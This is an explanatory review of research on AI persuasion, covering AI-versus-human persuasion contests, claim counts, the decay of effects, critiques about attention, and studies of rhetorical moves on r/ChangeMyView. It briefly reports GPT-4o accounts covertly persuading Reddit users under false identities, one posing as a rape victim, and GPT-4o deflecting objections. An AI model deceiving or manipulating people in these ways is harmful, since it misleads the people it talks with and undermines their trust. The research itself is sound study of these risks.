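The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity to suit the human side. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Their opponent was Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently successful model in the earlier experiments. Dense political information had been less effective at moving people to act, so the researchers told the model to explain what an individual donation achieves.

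In the June version, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control chat and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. AI increased both the share of people who donated and the amount donors gave. AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers according to the June version, and more than three times as effective according to the November abstract.

The ratio is uncertain because the June estimate for the canvassers had a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 12.8 pence. If their true effect were 3 pence, the same AI result would be almost six times as large as theirs, and if it were 12 pence, less than one and a half times. The difference between the two sides is a better guide. The June estimate of that difference was 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, so the AI's lead is well established.

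Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the paper overstates this result because the donations were fractions of a pound. By comparison, the canvassing firm has raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The targets were also giving away a bonus they had just received. The experiment shows that AI can affect what people do with a small windfall, but whether it can persuade them to make larger sacrifices remains untested.

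### Why AI did better

The researchers suspected that AI's advantage came from how much it could say in the time available. To test this, they constrained an AI to match the elite debaters' averages from the first experiment, with messages of about 51 words that each took about 92 seconds to send.

The models didn't keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted each model's target length every day:

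new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here, E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of conversations already completed. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its overall average to 51.

Under these limits on speed and length, the AI lost its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters and tied with them. Targets were randomly assigned to the normal or the constrained AI, so this is good evidence that speed and length caused much of its advantage. Nobody would impose these limits on a model outside an experiment, so the hazard remains even though the tie helps explain it.

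Hackenburg and colleagues believe the extra room mattered because the AI used it to give more information. An automated system identified claims in the persuaders' messages that were specific enough to fact-check, whether or not they were true. The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12.

The targets' ratings of their partners support this explanation. Under the constraint, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much the target had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of how well the partner understood the target and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only 6 or 7. Targets also rated the constrained AI as more human, so it can't have lost its advantage by seeming less human.

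Similar ratings from the donation experiment are a reason for some caution. The AI's instructions covered only the effect of donations, yet targets rated it above the canvassers on all seven possible reasons for giving the researchers asked about. Its largest lead was on encouraging people to plan how they would donate, which wasn't in its instructions. The AI may have used all seven approaches. But people who find a conversation persuasive may also give it high marks for everything, in which case the ratings would be little help in explaining why it worked.

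### What the claim counts can show

Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims closely tracked the average attitude shift. A straight line based on the logarithm of the claim count accounts for 89% of the variation between the conditions' average effects (R² = 0.89). Each tripling of the count therefore predicts the same increase in persuasion, so going from 4 claims to 12 should help as much as going from 12 to 36.

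A relationship this strong across 13 conditions is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it describes averages. Suppose three groups of persuaders average 4, 12 and 36 claims per conversation and move attitudes by an average of 4, 8 and 12 points. These averages fit the line perfectly, with an R-squared of 1, but within each group, the conversations with more claims might be no more persuasive than the others, or even less so. Averaging also removes most of the differences between individual targets, so an R-squared of 0.89 doesn't mean that claim counts could predict how a given person will respond.

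Persuaders who made more claims also wrote longer messages and replied faster, and they may have chosen better examples or answered objections more fully. Any of these differences could have both changed minds and raised the claim count. The experiment with the constrained AI doesn't separate these explanations, because cutting a message to 51 words removes reasoning as well as facts.

The researchers also analysed individual conversations. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was less than 1.5 points in either direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is what one would expect if AI's lead came from making more claims. But the target's openness may also affect the number of claims, since a receptive target may stay longer and ask more questions, which gives the persuader time to make more.

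A stronger test would keep length and speed fixed and randomly vary the number of claims. Randomised comparisons of prompted strategies come closer to this. In these contests, every AI had instructions to provide information, so we can't tell how well it would have done with a different strategy.

The explanation matters for predicting where AI would keep its advantage. A debater who writes 51 words every 92 seconds is writing about 33 words a minute, while people commonly speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, a person could deliver several times as much information, and much of AI's lead might disappear. Hackenburg and colleagues say that people may do better or worse in speech or face to face. They also cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, although those studies didn't involve a contest between people and AI.

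### How long the effect lasted

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the targets to answer the same questions again. A median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two experiments, and five months since those in the canvasser experiment. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating £1.

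About 15% of AI's original effect therefore remained. This doesn't show that AI's influence lasts longer than a person's, because if the canvassers' effect of 6.9 points had faded at the same rate, only about 1 point would be left, which is much harder to distinguish from zero. The follow-up also depended on people choosing to return, and the researchers hadn't preregistered it.

Some changes of mind may last longer. Linch cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect was still present two months later. But that follow-up came much sooner. The topics also differ, since a chatbot can rebut the factual claims in a conspiracy theory, while opinions on the monarchy depend partly on values.

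How much the decay matters depends on what the persuader wants. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs the effect to last one day, and a fundraiser or a swindler may need it to last only until the person sends the money. A government that wants to change what a population believes about a war needs a longer-lasting effect. It could also have the chatbot talk to people repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

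### Whether people would listen

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the effects in experiments are real but argues that this setup skips the hardest part of persuasion, which is getting people's attention. He thinks few people will spend a quarter of an hour discussing pensions with a stranger's chatbot, so he expects attention to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future.

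His cost figures fit this argument. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, takes $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is only 25 to 52%. If the conversation itself costs almost nothing, most of the $48 to $75 is spent on finding people and getting them to respond, which AI doesn't make much cheaper.

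Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that persuasion in experiments doesn't translate into persuasion in the real world. His main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026, along with foreign influence operations and automated accounts on social media.

The most relevant of his examples is a campaign that used AI chatbots to canvass by text message. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting 100,000 people would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 conversations of that length. Many of the other replies may also have led to real conversations, since the median conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments took 14 minutes.

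Even on the most generous assumption, the overall effect would be small. If all 1,700 people who replied moved by the full 12.9 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be

0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.22 points

on a scale of 100. A small average could still matter in a close race, and software can contact more people cheaply. On the other hand, people who reply to a political text may already agree with it. A proper comparison would also need to know how many voters reply when a person sends the messages, which Tadepalli doesn't give.

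His other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who accounted for about 90% of that spending, then lost heavily. But this doesn't test how well AI persuades in conversation, because an advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections. In the British experiment that Simon describes, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than static messages.

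Tadepalli also reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This makes a large hidden effect less likely, though an election result has many causes and there is no control group. Democrats might have won by more without the messages, and the polls would already have picked up any effect from earlier in the year.

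The influence operations he mentions had little success. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some had a chatbot write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that a capable model doesn't guarantee an audience, but weaker evidence that no operation succeeds. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects, and those that people mistake for ordinary conversation are harder to detect.

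Similar doubts apply to his observation that automated accounts on social media don't seem to persuade anyone, because people rarely announce that an anonymous post has changed their mind. The evidence supports the claims that attention is a serious obstacle and that nobody has shown a large effect outside experiments, but it doesn't show that there is no such effect.

Linch, however, recounts a test in which researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to post on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling the users. The AI's accounts reportedly ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. OpenAI had put the same model at about the 78th percentile by asking contractors to rate similar arguments. The Zurich accounts also used false identities, including that of a rape victim.

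The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The users weren't paid and didn't know they were in an experiment, so AI persuasion can evidently work outside a paid study. But people go to that forum because they are willing to read opposing arguments, so the study didn't address Simon's problem of attention. The study also suggests that ordinary experiments could understate the hazard, because their rules forbid some of the lies an unscrupulous operator would use.

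Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. He places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion overall. His definition goes well beyond a single conversation to include building relationships, attracting attention and changing what a whole society treats as acceptable, so a model could beat debaters in a 14-minute chat and still be mediocre at most of what he counts as persuasion.

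### What the researchers concede

Hackenburg and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. The June version, which came before both Simon's article and Tadepalli's, says that sustained conversations are hard to reproduce outside paid surveys and that the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. The revised version adds that people who wouldn't choose to have such a conversation might react differently, and that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to friends, doctors and others whom the listener already trusts.

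They are more doubtful that people will protect themselves by dismissing whatever they recognise as AI. In earlier research, labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that disclosure can even make an AI more persuasive. In its experiments, a language model wrote the replies in every conversation, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine.

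That finding suggests that AI's lead might have been larger if Hackenburg and colleagues had told targets who their partners were. Tomaino's topics were less serious, though, and one conversation was about whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The participants had also agreed to talk, whereas in daily life someone who recognises a campaign's chatbot may never reply to it.

The critics and the researchers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The contests measure what happens once a conversation has begun, and the critics mostly argue that few such conversations will take place. A campaign could test both by randomly assigning voters to receive messages from a chatbot, a person or nobody, and then surveying everyone in each group, including those who never replied. The difference between the groups would reflect both the difficulty of getting attention and the effect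 of the conversation.

The attention problem affects some persuaders much more than others. A campaign has to interrupt people, but a company whose chatbot they already consult doesn't. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the technology. They also think small charities, activists and people who represent themselves in court might benefit, because they could afford skilled advocacy for the first time. Clark also sees control of the technology as the central issue. He worries that a market would make advertising far more effective, while a government monopoly could help an authoritarian regime stay in power.

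## Common ground, reframing and other moves as they appear in transcripts

Hackenburg and colleagues counted fact-checkable claims, but persuaders also agree with part of what the listener has said, change the question, attack her reasoning or claim to be experts. To find out which of these moves win, researchers first have to recognise them in transcripts, where one sentence may contain several.

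### Recognising the moves

Suppose a resident of the ferry town writes, "We should keep the ferry. A bridge would cost a fortune to build, and the ferry jobs keep this town alive." An advocate for the bridge could reply with any of these moves:

| Move | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | Grants a point that the other person holds | "You're right, a bridge costs far more to build." |
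| Empathy | Shows an understanding of the other person's concerns | "If my family worked on the ferry, I'd be worried too." |
| Reframing: new question | Changes what the dispute turns on | "Let's compare what they cost over thirty years." |
| Reframing: new definition | Changes what a key word means | "A town is alive when its young people can afford to stay." |
| Reframing: the listener's values | Ties the speaker's side to something the listener cares about | "You want us to look after our own, and a bridge gets them to hospital in a storm." |
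| Direct challenge | Attacks the other person's reasoning or assumptions | "You've ignored what the ferry costs to run." |
| Evidence | Offers a fact, figure or example | "Storms stopped the ferry on 31 days last year." |
| Credibility appeal | Gives a reason to trust the speaker or a source | "I've built bridges for twenty years." |
| Deflection | Changes the subject to avoid the point | "The council wastes money on everything." |

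In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) looked for these seven moves and three others on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. They explain concession through common ground, the propositions that both parties accept. Once the advocate grants that a bridge costs more to build, he and the resident can both argue from that point. If he tells her she has ignored the ferry's running costs, he disputes something she took for granted, and she may spend her next turn defending it.

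A concession usually comes before a disagreement. Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, define it as a sequence in which one person makes a point and a second person accepts it, then makes a contrasting point. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) instead uses the word for a persuader abandoning its assigned side. Models did this in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false claim, but in only 1 of 1,467 where the claim was true.

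Praise such as "What a thoughtful point" flatters the resident without granting anything she said, though it can look like a concession. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) label such praise "validation" and count it separately.

Empathy has two meanings as well. Freeborn and colleagues use the word for a speaker showing concern for the listener. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, it means trying to make the listener feel for someone else, often by telling a story. The advocate would use the second kind if he described a nurse who can't get home when the ferry stops.

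Reframing and deflection both change what the conversation is about. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the resident's original claim would still be at stake if she accepted the change. Asking her to compare costs over thirty years is reframing, because the answer might lead her to prefer the bridge. Saying that the council wastes money is deflection, because she could agree and learn nothing about whether to keep the ferry. When the new frame appeals to the listener's own values, researchers often call it moral reframing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) includes moral reframing among the strategies that models were told to use.

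### The salary exchange

Freeborn and colleagues illustrate their argument with a post claiming that a high salary in an unpleasant job is better than a lower one in an enjoyable job. Two people challenged it. The unsuccessful challenger opens with "The problem with that line of thinking" and tells the poster that the calculation leaves out happiness.

In the successful reply, the challenger first agrees up to a point, saying that moving from a fun job at $25,000 to a dull one at $70,000 would probably make them happier too. But the challenger argues that once people are comfortable, extra money matters less and loving the work matters more, and then describes turning down a better-paid job.

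Both challengers raise much the same objection, that happiness matters. One uses it to argue that the poster's reasoning is mistaken. The other first agrees that the reasoning holds for a particular range of salaries, a claim the poster can check against experience.

The challenger concedes the poster's point up to the word "but", then changes the question from whether pay or enjoyment matters more to how much pay a person needs before enjoyment matters more. The poster can accept this reframing and still believe that money makes people happier. The story about the rejected job is both evidence and a credibility appeal, because the challenger has faced the same choice.

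The threshold is part of both the concession and the reframing, because it limits what the challenger grants and supplies the new question. Someone labelling the whole reply would therefore mark both moves.

Which belief the challenger concedes also matters. The successful challenger grants a belief behind the poster's conclusion, that money improves people's lives, but still disputes the conclusion itself. Freeborn and colleagues contrast this reply with one that compromises by saying that well-paid, unpleasant jobs are only somewhat better. That compromise would weaken the challenger's own conclusion.

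A single pair of replies can't show why one of them worked. The successful one was also less accusatory and included a personal story.

### What happened in 3,051 discussions

To look for a wider pattern, Freeborn and colleagues used a collection of r/ChangeMyView discussions from *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016). The collection contains 3,051 original posts and 293,297 comments. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

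A language model first described the strategies in each reply in its own words, which produced about 1,700 different phrases. The researchers used clustering and their own review to group these phrases into ten categories. Each reply then received a 1 for every category the model found in it and a 0 for the others.

Separately, Llama 3 read each discussion up to a randomly chosen turn and rated the chance of a delta from 1 to 10. Freeborn and colleagues converted each rating k to a probability with the formula p = (k − 1) / 9, so a 7 became about 0.67. They wanted to know whether the labelled moves could improve on a model's prediction from the text alone.

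They used logistic regression, which relates the moves to the probability P of a delta:

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + ... + b₁₀s₁₀

Each s is 1 if a move is present and 0 if not, and each b is a coefficient that the regression estimates. A positive coefficient means that the move goes with a higher chance of a delta. A second version of the regression added Llama's forecast. A third also multiplied each move by that forecast, so that a move could matter more in some discussions than in others. The third version predicted best and gave these coefficients:

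| Move | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Empathy | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Credibility appeal | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Emotional appeal | +0.02 | 0.805 |
| Setting limits | −0.10 | 0.519 |
| Reframing | −0.11 | 0.086 |
| Alternative perspective | −0.14 | 0.157 |
| Logic and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Direct challenge | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Deflection | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

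In an ordinary logistic regression, a coefficient of 0.86 multiplies the odds by e^0.86, or about 2.4. That would raise a 30% chance of a delta to about 50%. The real association may be smaller, because this version multiplies each move by the forecast. If the coefficient applies to that product, a forecast of 0.5 halves the effective coefficient to 0.43, and the chance rises from 30% to about 40%.

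The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the move had no association with deltas. Four of the coefficients are very unlikely to be due to chance. The one for evidence is less certain because its p-value is not below 0.005, the threshold under a common correction for testing ten moves at once. Reframing has no statistically significant association with deltas. The regression has no term for a concession followed by reframing, so it doesn't test whether the combination in the salary reply works better than either move alone.

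### How far to trust the coefficients

A model assigned the labels, and people have checked few of them. The researchers read 200 replies and found the concession and challenge labels convincing and the empathy label moderately so. They were still carrying out a formal comparison between human labellers. They expect labelling errors to make the associations look weaker, which is right for random errors. Systematic errors could make the associations look stronger, for example if the model tends to label any friendly reply as a concession.

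Freeborn and colleagues also don't specify whether they excluded the posters' own replies. This could matter a great deal, because a poster who writes "fair enough, I hadn't thought of that" is conceding and is probably about to award a delta.

The moves weren't assigned at random, so other factors may explain why some seem to work. People may concede more in discussions where the two sides are already close, or on topics where minds change easily. Longer replies also tend to win on this forum, and they leave more room for both a concession and an argument. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet controlled for length, topic or position in the discussion. They doubt that politeness explains the results, because credibility appeals should then have worked too. But credibility appeals, such as "I've built bridges for twenty years", aren't necessarily polite, so their failure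 doesn't rule out that explanation.

The forecast was also easy to improve on. After calibration, its Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) was 0.24. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

Everyone who posts on the forum has invited disagreement, and its rules forbid rudeness. A resident whose job depends on the ferry and who never asked for a debate may react differently to the same concession.

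Musi and colleagues had earlier found little sign that concessions help, using data from the same forum. They compared winning and losing replies to the same posts, looking for concessions introduced by "but", "though", "however" or "while". In a sample of 1,000 uses of these words, an expert found 99 concessions in winning replies and 130 in losing ones. Paid online workers labelled a larger sample and found 165 and 194. But losing replies also contained more of the four words. Winning replies had 42% of the four words in the full dataset, 43% of the concessions the expert found and 46% of those the workers found, so the words introduced concessions at similar rates in winning and losing replies.

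The two studies may be compatible, because Musi and colleagues used a narrower definition and could miss concessions that used none of those words. But comparing replies to the same post removes most differences in topic and in how open the poster was. Their result is a good reason to suspect that part of the +0.86 reflects the kind of discussion in which people concede.

### Disagreement about a background assumption

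Freeborn and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for expecting concession to help. In their model, two people disagree about a claim because they disagree about an assumption behind it. Take the claim that the bridge is the better choice and the assumption that the engineers' report is reliable. Suppose both people would give the claim a probability of 0.8 if the report is reliable and 0.3 if it isn't. Each person's belief in the claim is then

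P(claim) = 0.8 × P(reliable) + 0.3 × (1 − P(reliable))

The advocate gives the report a 0.7 chance of being reliable, and the resident gives it 0.2. An independent engineer then checks some of the figures and finds no mistakes, which doubles each person's odds that the report is reliable. The advocate's odds go from 7:3 to 14:3, a probability of 0.82, and the resident's go from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 0.33.

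Now suppose that the resident had come to trust the report more before hearing about the check, and started at 0.5. The three cases are:

| | Report reliable, before | Report reliable, after | Claim, before | Claim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Resident | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Resident with more trust | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The two people end up about 0.25 apart on the claim with the sceptical resident and about 0.08 apart with the more trusting one.

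Narrowing the initial gap on the assumption doesn't guarantee a proportional fall in the final disagreement, although Freeborn and colleagues say it does. In the example, the initial gap falls by 60%, from 0.5 to 0.2, and the final gap falls by 68%. The percentages differ because updating multiplies odds, which changes some probabilities more than others.

The gap always shrinks if one person moves towards the other, who doesn't move. If both move, it can grow. Starting beliefs of 0.8 and 0.5 lead to a final gap of 0.11 on the claim, while 0.3 and 0.05, which are closer together, lead to a gap of 0.18.

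The independent check alone reduces the disagreement with the sceptical resident only from 0.250 to 0.245, because both people become more confident at nearly the same rate. Almost all the improvement comes from the resident's greater trust in the report, which had already cut the disagreement to 0.10 before the check.

The model doesn't explain how a concession would produce that trust. When the advocate grants that a bridge costs more to build, he openly accepts a belief, but the resident's beliefs needn't change. To persuade her, the concession must also change what she thinks, for example about whether the advocate is fair. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that empathy does this by making the listener less likely to see the speaker as hostile. Concession could do the same, but the Reddit data contain no measure of trust.

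They also apply the model to the Senate hearing of September 2018, in which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave conflicting testimony. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later, 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The simple model can't produce this split, because evidence moves both sides in the same direction when they interpret it the same way. Earlier work by Jern, Chang and Kemp showed that larger models with several connected beliefs can produce it.

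Freeborn and colleagues also claim that concession helped most in discussions with a moderate chance of success, where people disagree about assumptions but not hopelessly. Their regression doesn't establish this, because multiplying a move by the forecast lets its effect on the log-odds rise or fall steadily as the forecast increases, but not peak in the middle.

### How winners take up the other side's points

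Tan and colleagues, who collected the Reddit discussions, had looked at wording instead of labelled moves. They paired each winning line of replies with the losing one in the same discussion whose opening reply used the most similar vocabulary, so the two challengers in a pair were making roughly the same case to the same person. This gave them 3,456 pairs to analyse and 807 to test their findings on.

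The researchers measured how much a reply borrows from the original post. If 20 of a reply's 80 different content words also appear in the post, the overlap is 25%. Winning replies had less overlap in content words than losing ones, so they brought in more new material. They also had more overlap in function words such as "the" and "of", which may mean their style was closer to the poster's. When the researchers cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, only the difference in content words remained.

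Winning and losing replies both started with vocabulary closer to the poster's and then moved away from it. This could happen if challengers conceded a point and then reframed the issue, or if they repeated a phrase to attack it, and word overlap can't distinguish the two. Quoting the poster directly in an opening reply wasn't associated with success.

Overlap measures alone picked the winner in 65.1% of the test pairs, against 59.6% for a method based on the replies' words. Calmer language and links to outside sources were also associated with success, even after the replies were cut to equal length. The result for links seems to conflict with the negative coefficient for evidence, since both come from the same forum. However, counting links is more objective than asking a model to identify evidence, and Tan and colleagues also compared replies to the same post. Neither study shows that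 adding a source would have changed the outcome.

One example shows that a reply can win without conceding anything. The poster argues that people should be free to drive at any speed unless they are reckless. The losing reply is a numbered list of objections, such as who would decide what counts as reckless. The challenger who earned a delta opens by saying bluntly that the idea has many problems. He or she then asks the poster to imagine one driver going 35 miles an hour and another wanting to go 65, and argues that speed limits help drivers know what to expect from one another. This reframes the question from whether drivers are comfortable at their own speed to whether other drivers can anticipate it.

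In front of an audience, winners also engage with the other side, but mostly to attack. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 public debates between teams of experts. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the team that gains more support wins.

The researchers looked for words that one team introduced during the open discussion and the other team then used at least twice. Each debate had about ten such words, and eventual winners took up more of their opponents' words than losers did. Three readers checked a random sample of 50 and judged that 13 didn't refer to a single idea. Of the other 37 points, opponents challenged 26 and supported 7, and 4 were unclear. The sample combines points taken up by winners and losers, so it shows how debaters usually respond to each other but not how the two groups differ.

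In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", one team said that 73% of millennials had volunteered for a charity in 2012. The other team replied that young people volunteer to get into college or because their school requires it. This was another case of reframing, as they changed what the figure meant without disputing it. They won, gaining 20% of the audience's votes to their opponents' 5%.

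Concession may look more useful on Reddit than in debates because different people decide the outcome. A challenger on Reddit has to convince the person whose view they dispute, while a debater has to convince an audience, not the other team. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics debates, the critic, whose reward depended on a judge, likewise conceded less often as training went on. But the contrast isn't clear-cut, because outside readers are also an audience, and Musi and colleagues found more concessions in the comments such readers had labelled persuasive in a separate collection of comments on news articles.

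### Reading a model's arguments

Text written by a model can be read the same way. For *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling* (2025), Ji, Hashemi and colleagues had models debate 146 contested topics to produce training examples for a classifier. They told the models to use or avoid one of four kinds of argument: causal, empirical, emotional or moral. Another model checked each argument and could return it for revision up to twice. This produced 11,420 arguments averaging 63 words.

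In one argument from the empirical category, the model argues against prioritizing the expansion of civil liberties. It first grants that civil liberties are important to consider, then says that some restrictions help people in a crisis. It cites a study in *The Lancet* on mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic, and says that temporary curfews during the 2011 London riots cut crime by 70% in the affected areas.

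The model opens with a weak concession. It grants only that liberties matter, which almost nobody would deny, whereas the challenger in the salary exchange named two salaries and agreed about that case. The model's evidence is two examples, both specific enough to check. The argument also shifts from the original question, whether expanding civil liberties should be a priority in general, to temporary restrictions in emergencies. A reader could call this reframing, or call it deflection because it leaves the general question unanswered.

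The label "empirical" describes only the kind of evidence offered, so the argument would get the same label if the 70% figure were invented. Ji and colleagues warn that the kind of argument someone uses is independent of whether it is true, and they didn't check the facts. Credibility appeals raise the same problem, because the instructions that evolved in Reedi and colleagues' tournaments told debaters to claim expertise.

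These debates are also a poor place to look for concession or empathy. Ji and colleagues told the models to avoid phrases such as "I understand" and "I appreciate", then removed many that still appeared. This made the arguments less repetitive but also removed some of the wording people use to concede a point.

Studies also draw category boundaries differently. Ji and colleagues count an anecdote as empirical, while *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) puts personal experience under ethos, the classical term for an appeal to credibility. The story about the rejected job would therefore count as evidence in the first study and as a credibility appeal in the second.

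Even with shared definitions and training, people often disagree about how to label an argument. Ji and colleagues asked 355 people to rate how clearly an argument used each of the four kinds. Their agreement was 0.15 on a five-point scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.32 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Copies of GPT-4o playing people of different backgrounds agreed with one another far more, at 0.54 and 0.80 respectively, but copies of one model may share its mistakes.

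The researchers then trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings. Its scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 with GPT-4o's, but only at 0.61 to 0.73 with the average human ratings. Noise in the human ratings explains some of that difference, but the classifier still mainly predicts how GPT-4o would rate an argument. Adding its four scores to a system that predicts how persuasive people find an argument raised the system's correlation with their ratings by about 0.03 on average.

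*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports that models in everyday conversations rely mostly on logic and evidence, even when nobody has asked them to persuade. Deflection is more revealing than evidence because models use it unevenly. Frantzi and colleagues had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model had instructions to hold one of these positions or neither, but not to persuade.

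When GPT-4o argued that feminism has gone too far, it changed the subject to avoid a point in 55% of conversations, compared with 21 to 27% in the other two conditions. It engaged with the reasons of 24.5% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough. Its "too far" arguments were also less persuasive, moving opinions by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 0.96 for "not far enough".

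Reframing can't explain that difference, because the label applied to 98% of conversations whichever side the model took. High agreement between a model and human coders means little for a label this common, since a coder who always answered yes would be right almost every time.

Deflection may not have caused the weaker effect either. GPT-4o may have had fewer good arguments for that side and changed the subject when it had no answer. The same may be true of the people who deflected on Reddit, in which case the −0.48 partly measures how weak their arguments were.

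## Whether shared ground or the volume of facts changes more minds

On r/ChangeMyView, replies that earned a delta tended to contain concessions and empathy, while evidence had a weak negative association with success. Experiments with AI persuaders suggest nearly the opposite. In the contests with expert humans, for instance, groups of persuaders who made more fact-checkable claims changed attitudes more. An advocate for the bridge with time for only a few sentences may have to choose between conceding the resident's point about building costs and giving her another fact about the ferry.

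### A randomised comparison of strategies

The fullest comparison comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the large British experiment that Simon describes. Its three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and included 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, the participant chatted with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and the researchers measured how much the participant's attitude shifted. The conversations covered 707 policy stances, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions.

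For each conversation, software randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The plain prompt just told it to be as persuasive as it could, and the other seven described a strategy:

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the plain prompt, in points | Claims per conversation (third study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinions | +2.29 | 21.8 |
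| Mixed | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell a story about someone's experience | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Find the listener's values and tie the stance to them | −0.78 | 2.1 |
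| Deep canvassing | Ask questions and listen before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Compared with a control group, the plain prompt moved attitudes by 8.3 points and the information prompt by 10.6, or 27% more. Moral reframing and deep canvassing also changed minds, but less than the plain prompt, which gave the models no strategy. Much of the shortfall came from the third study, which tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In that study, deep canvassing moved attitudes 3.5 points less than the plain prompt, and moral reframing 1.8 points less. These models may have been especially good at arguing from facts, in which case spending time on questions would have reduced their persuasiveness more.

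In deep canvassing, human canvassers ask questions without passing judgment, listen, and exchange experiences with the voter. The model's deep canvassing prompt called for open-ended questions and reflective listening, followed by evidence or anecdotes, but not for an exchange of experiences. The storytelling prompt did invite listeners to share their own experiences, but it told the model to begin with a story about someone it had recently talked to online, whom it would normally have had to invent. The conversations were also short, at seven turns on average, and participants could leave after two, so a model that spent its first turns asking questions had little time left to argue.

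No prompt told the model to concede anything. The deep canvassing prompt told it to validate the listener's emotions, which is closer to empathy, so the results conflict more directly with the Reddit finding on empathy than with the one on concession. They also conflict with the finding that direct challenges were negatively associated with deltas, because the debate prompt, which told the model to rebut the listener's counter-arguments, beat the plain prompt.

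### How much the number of claims explains

Across the eight prompts, persuasion rose by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to nearly perfect.

The social norms prompt is an exception. In the third study, it produced 7.6 more claims per conversation than the plain prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been 2.3 points more persuasive, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. The prompt asked for local support figures and endorsements, so many of its claims were probably about what other people think. Hearing that most of her neighbours want the bridge doesn't tell a resident whether it is a good idea. The content of the claims therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

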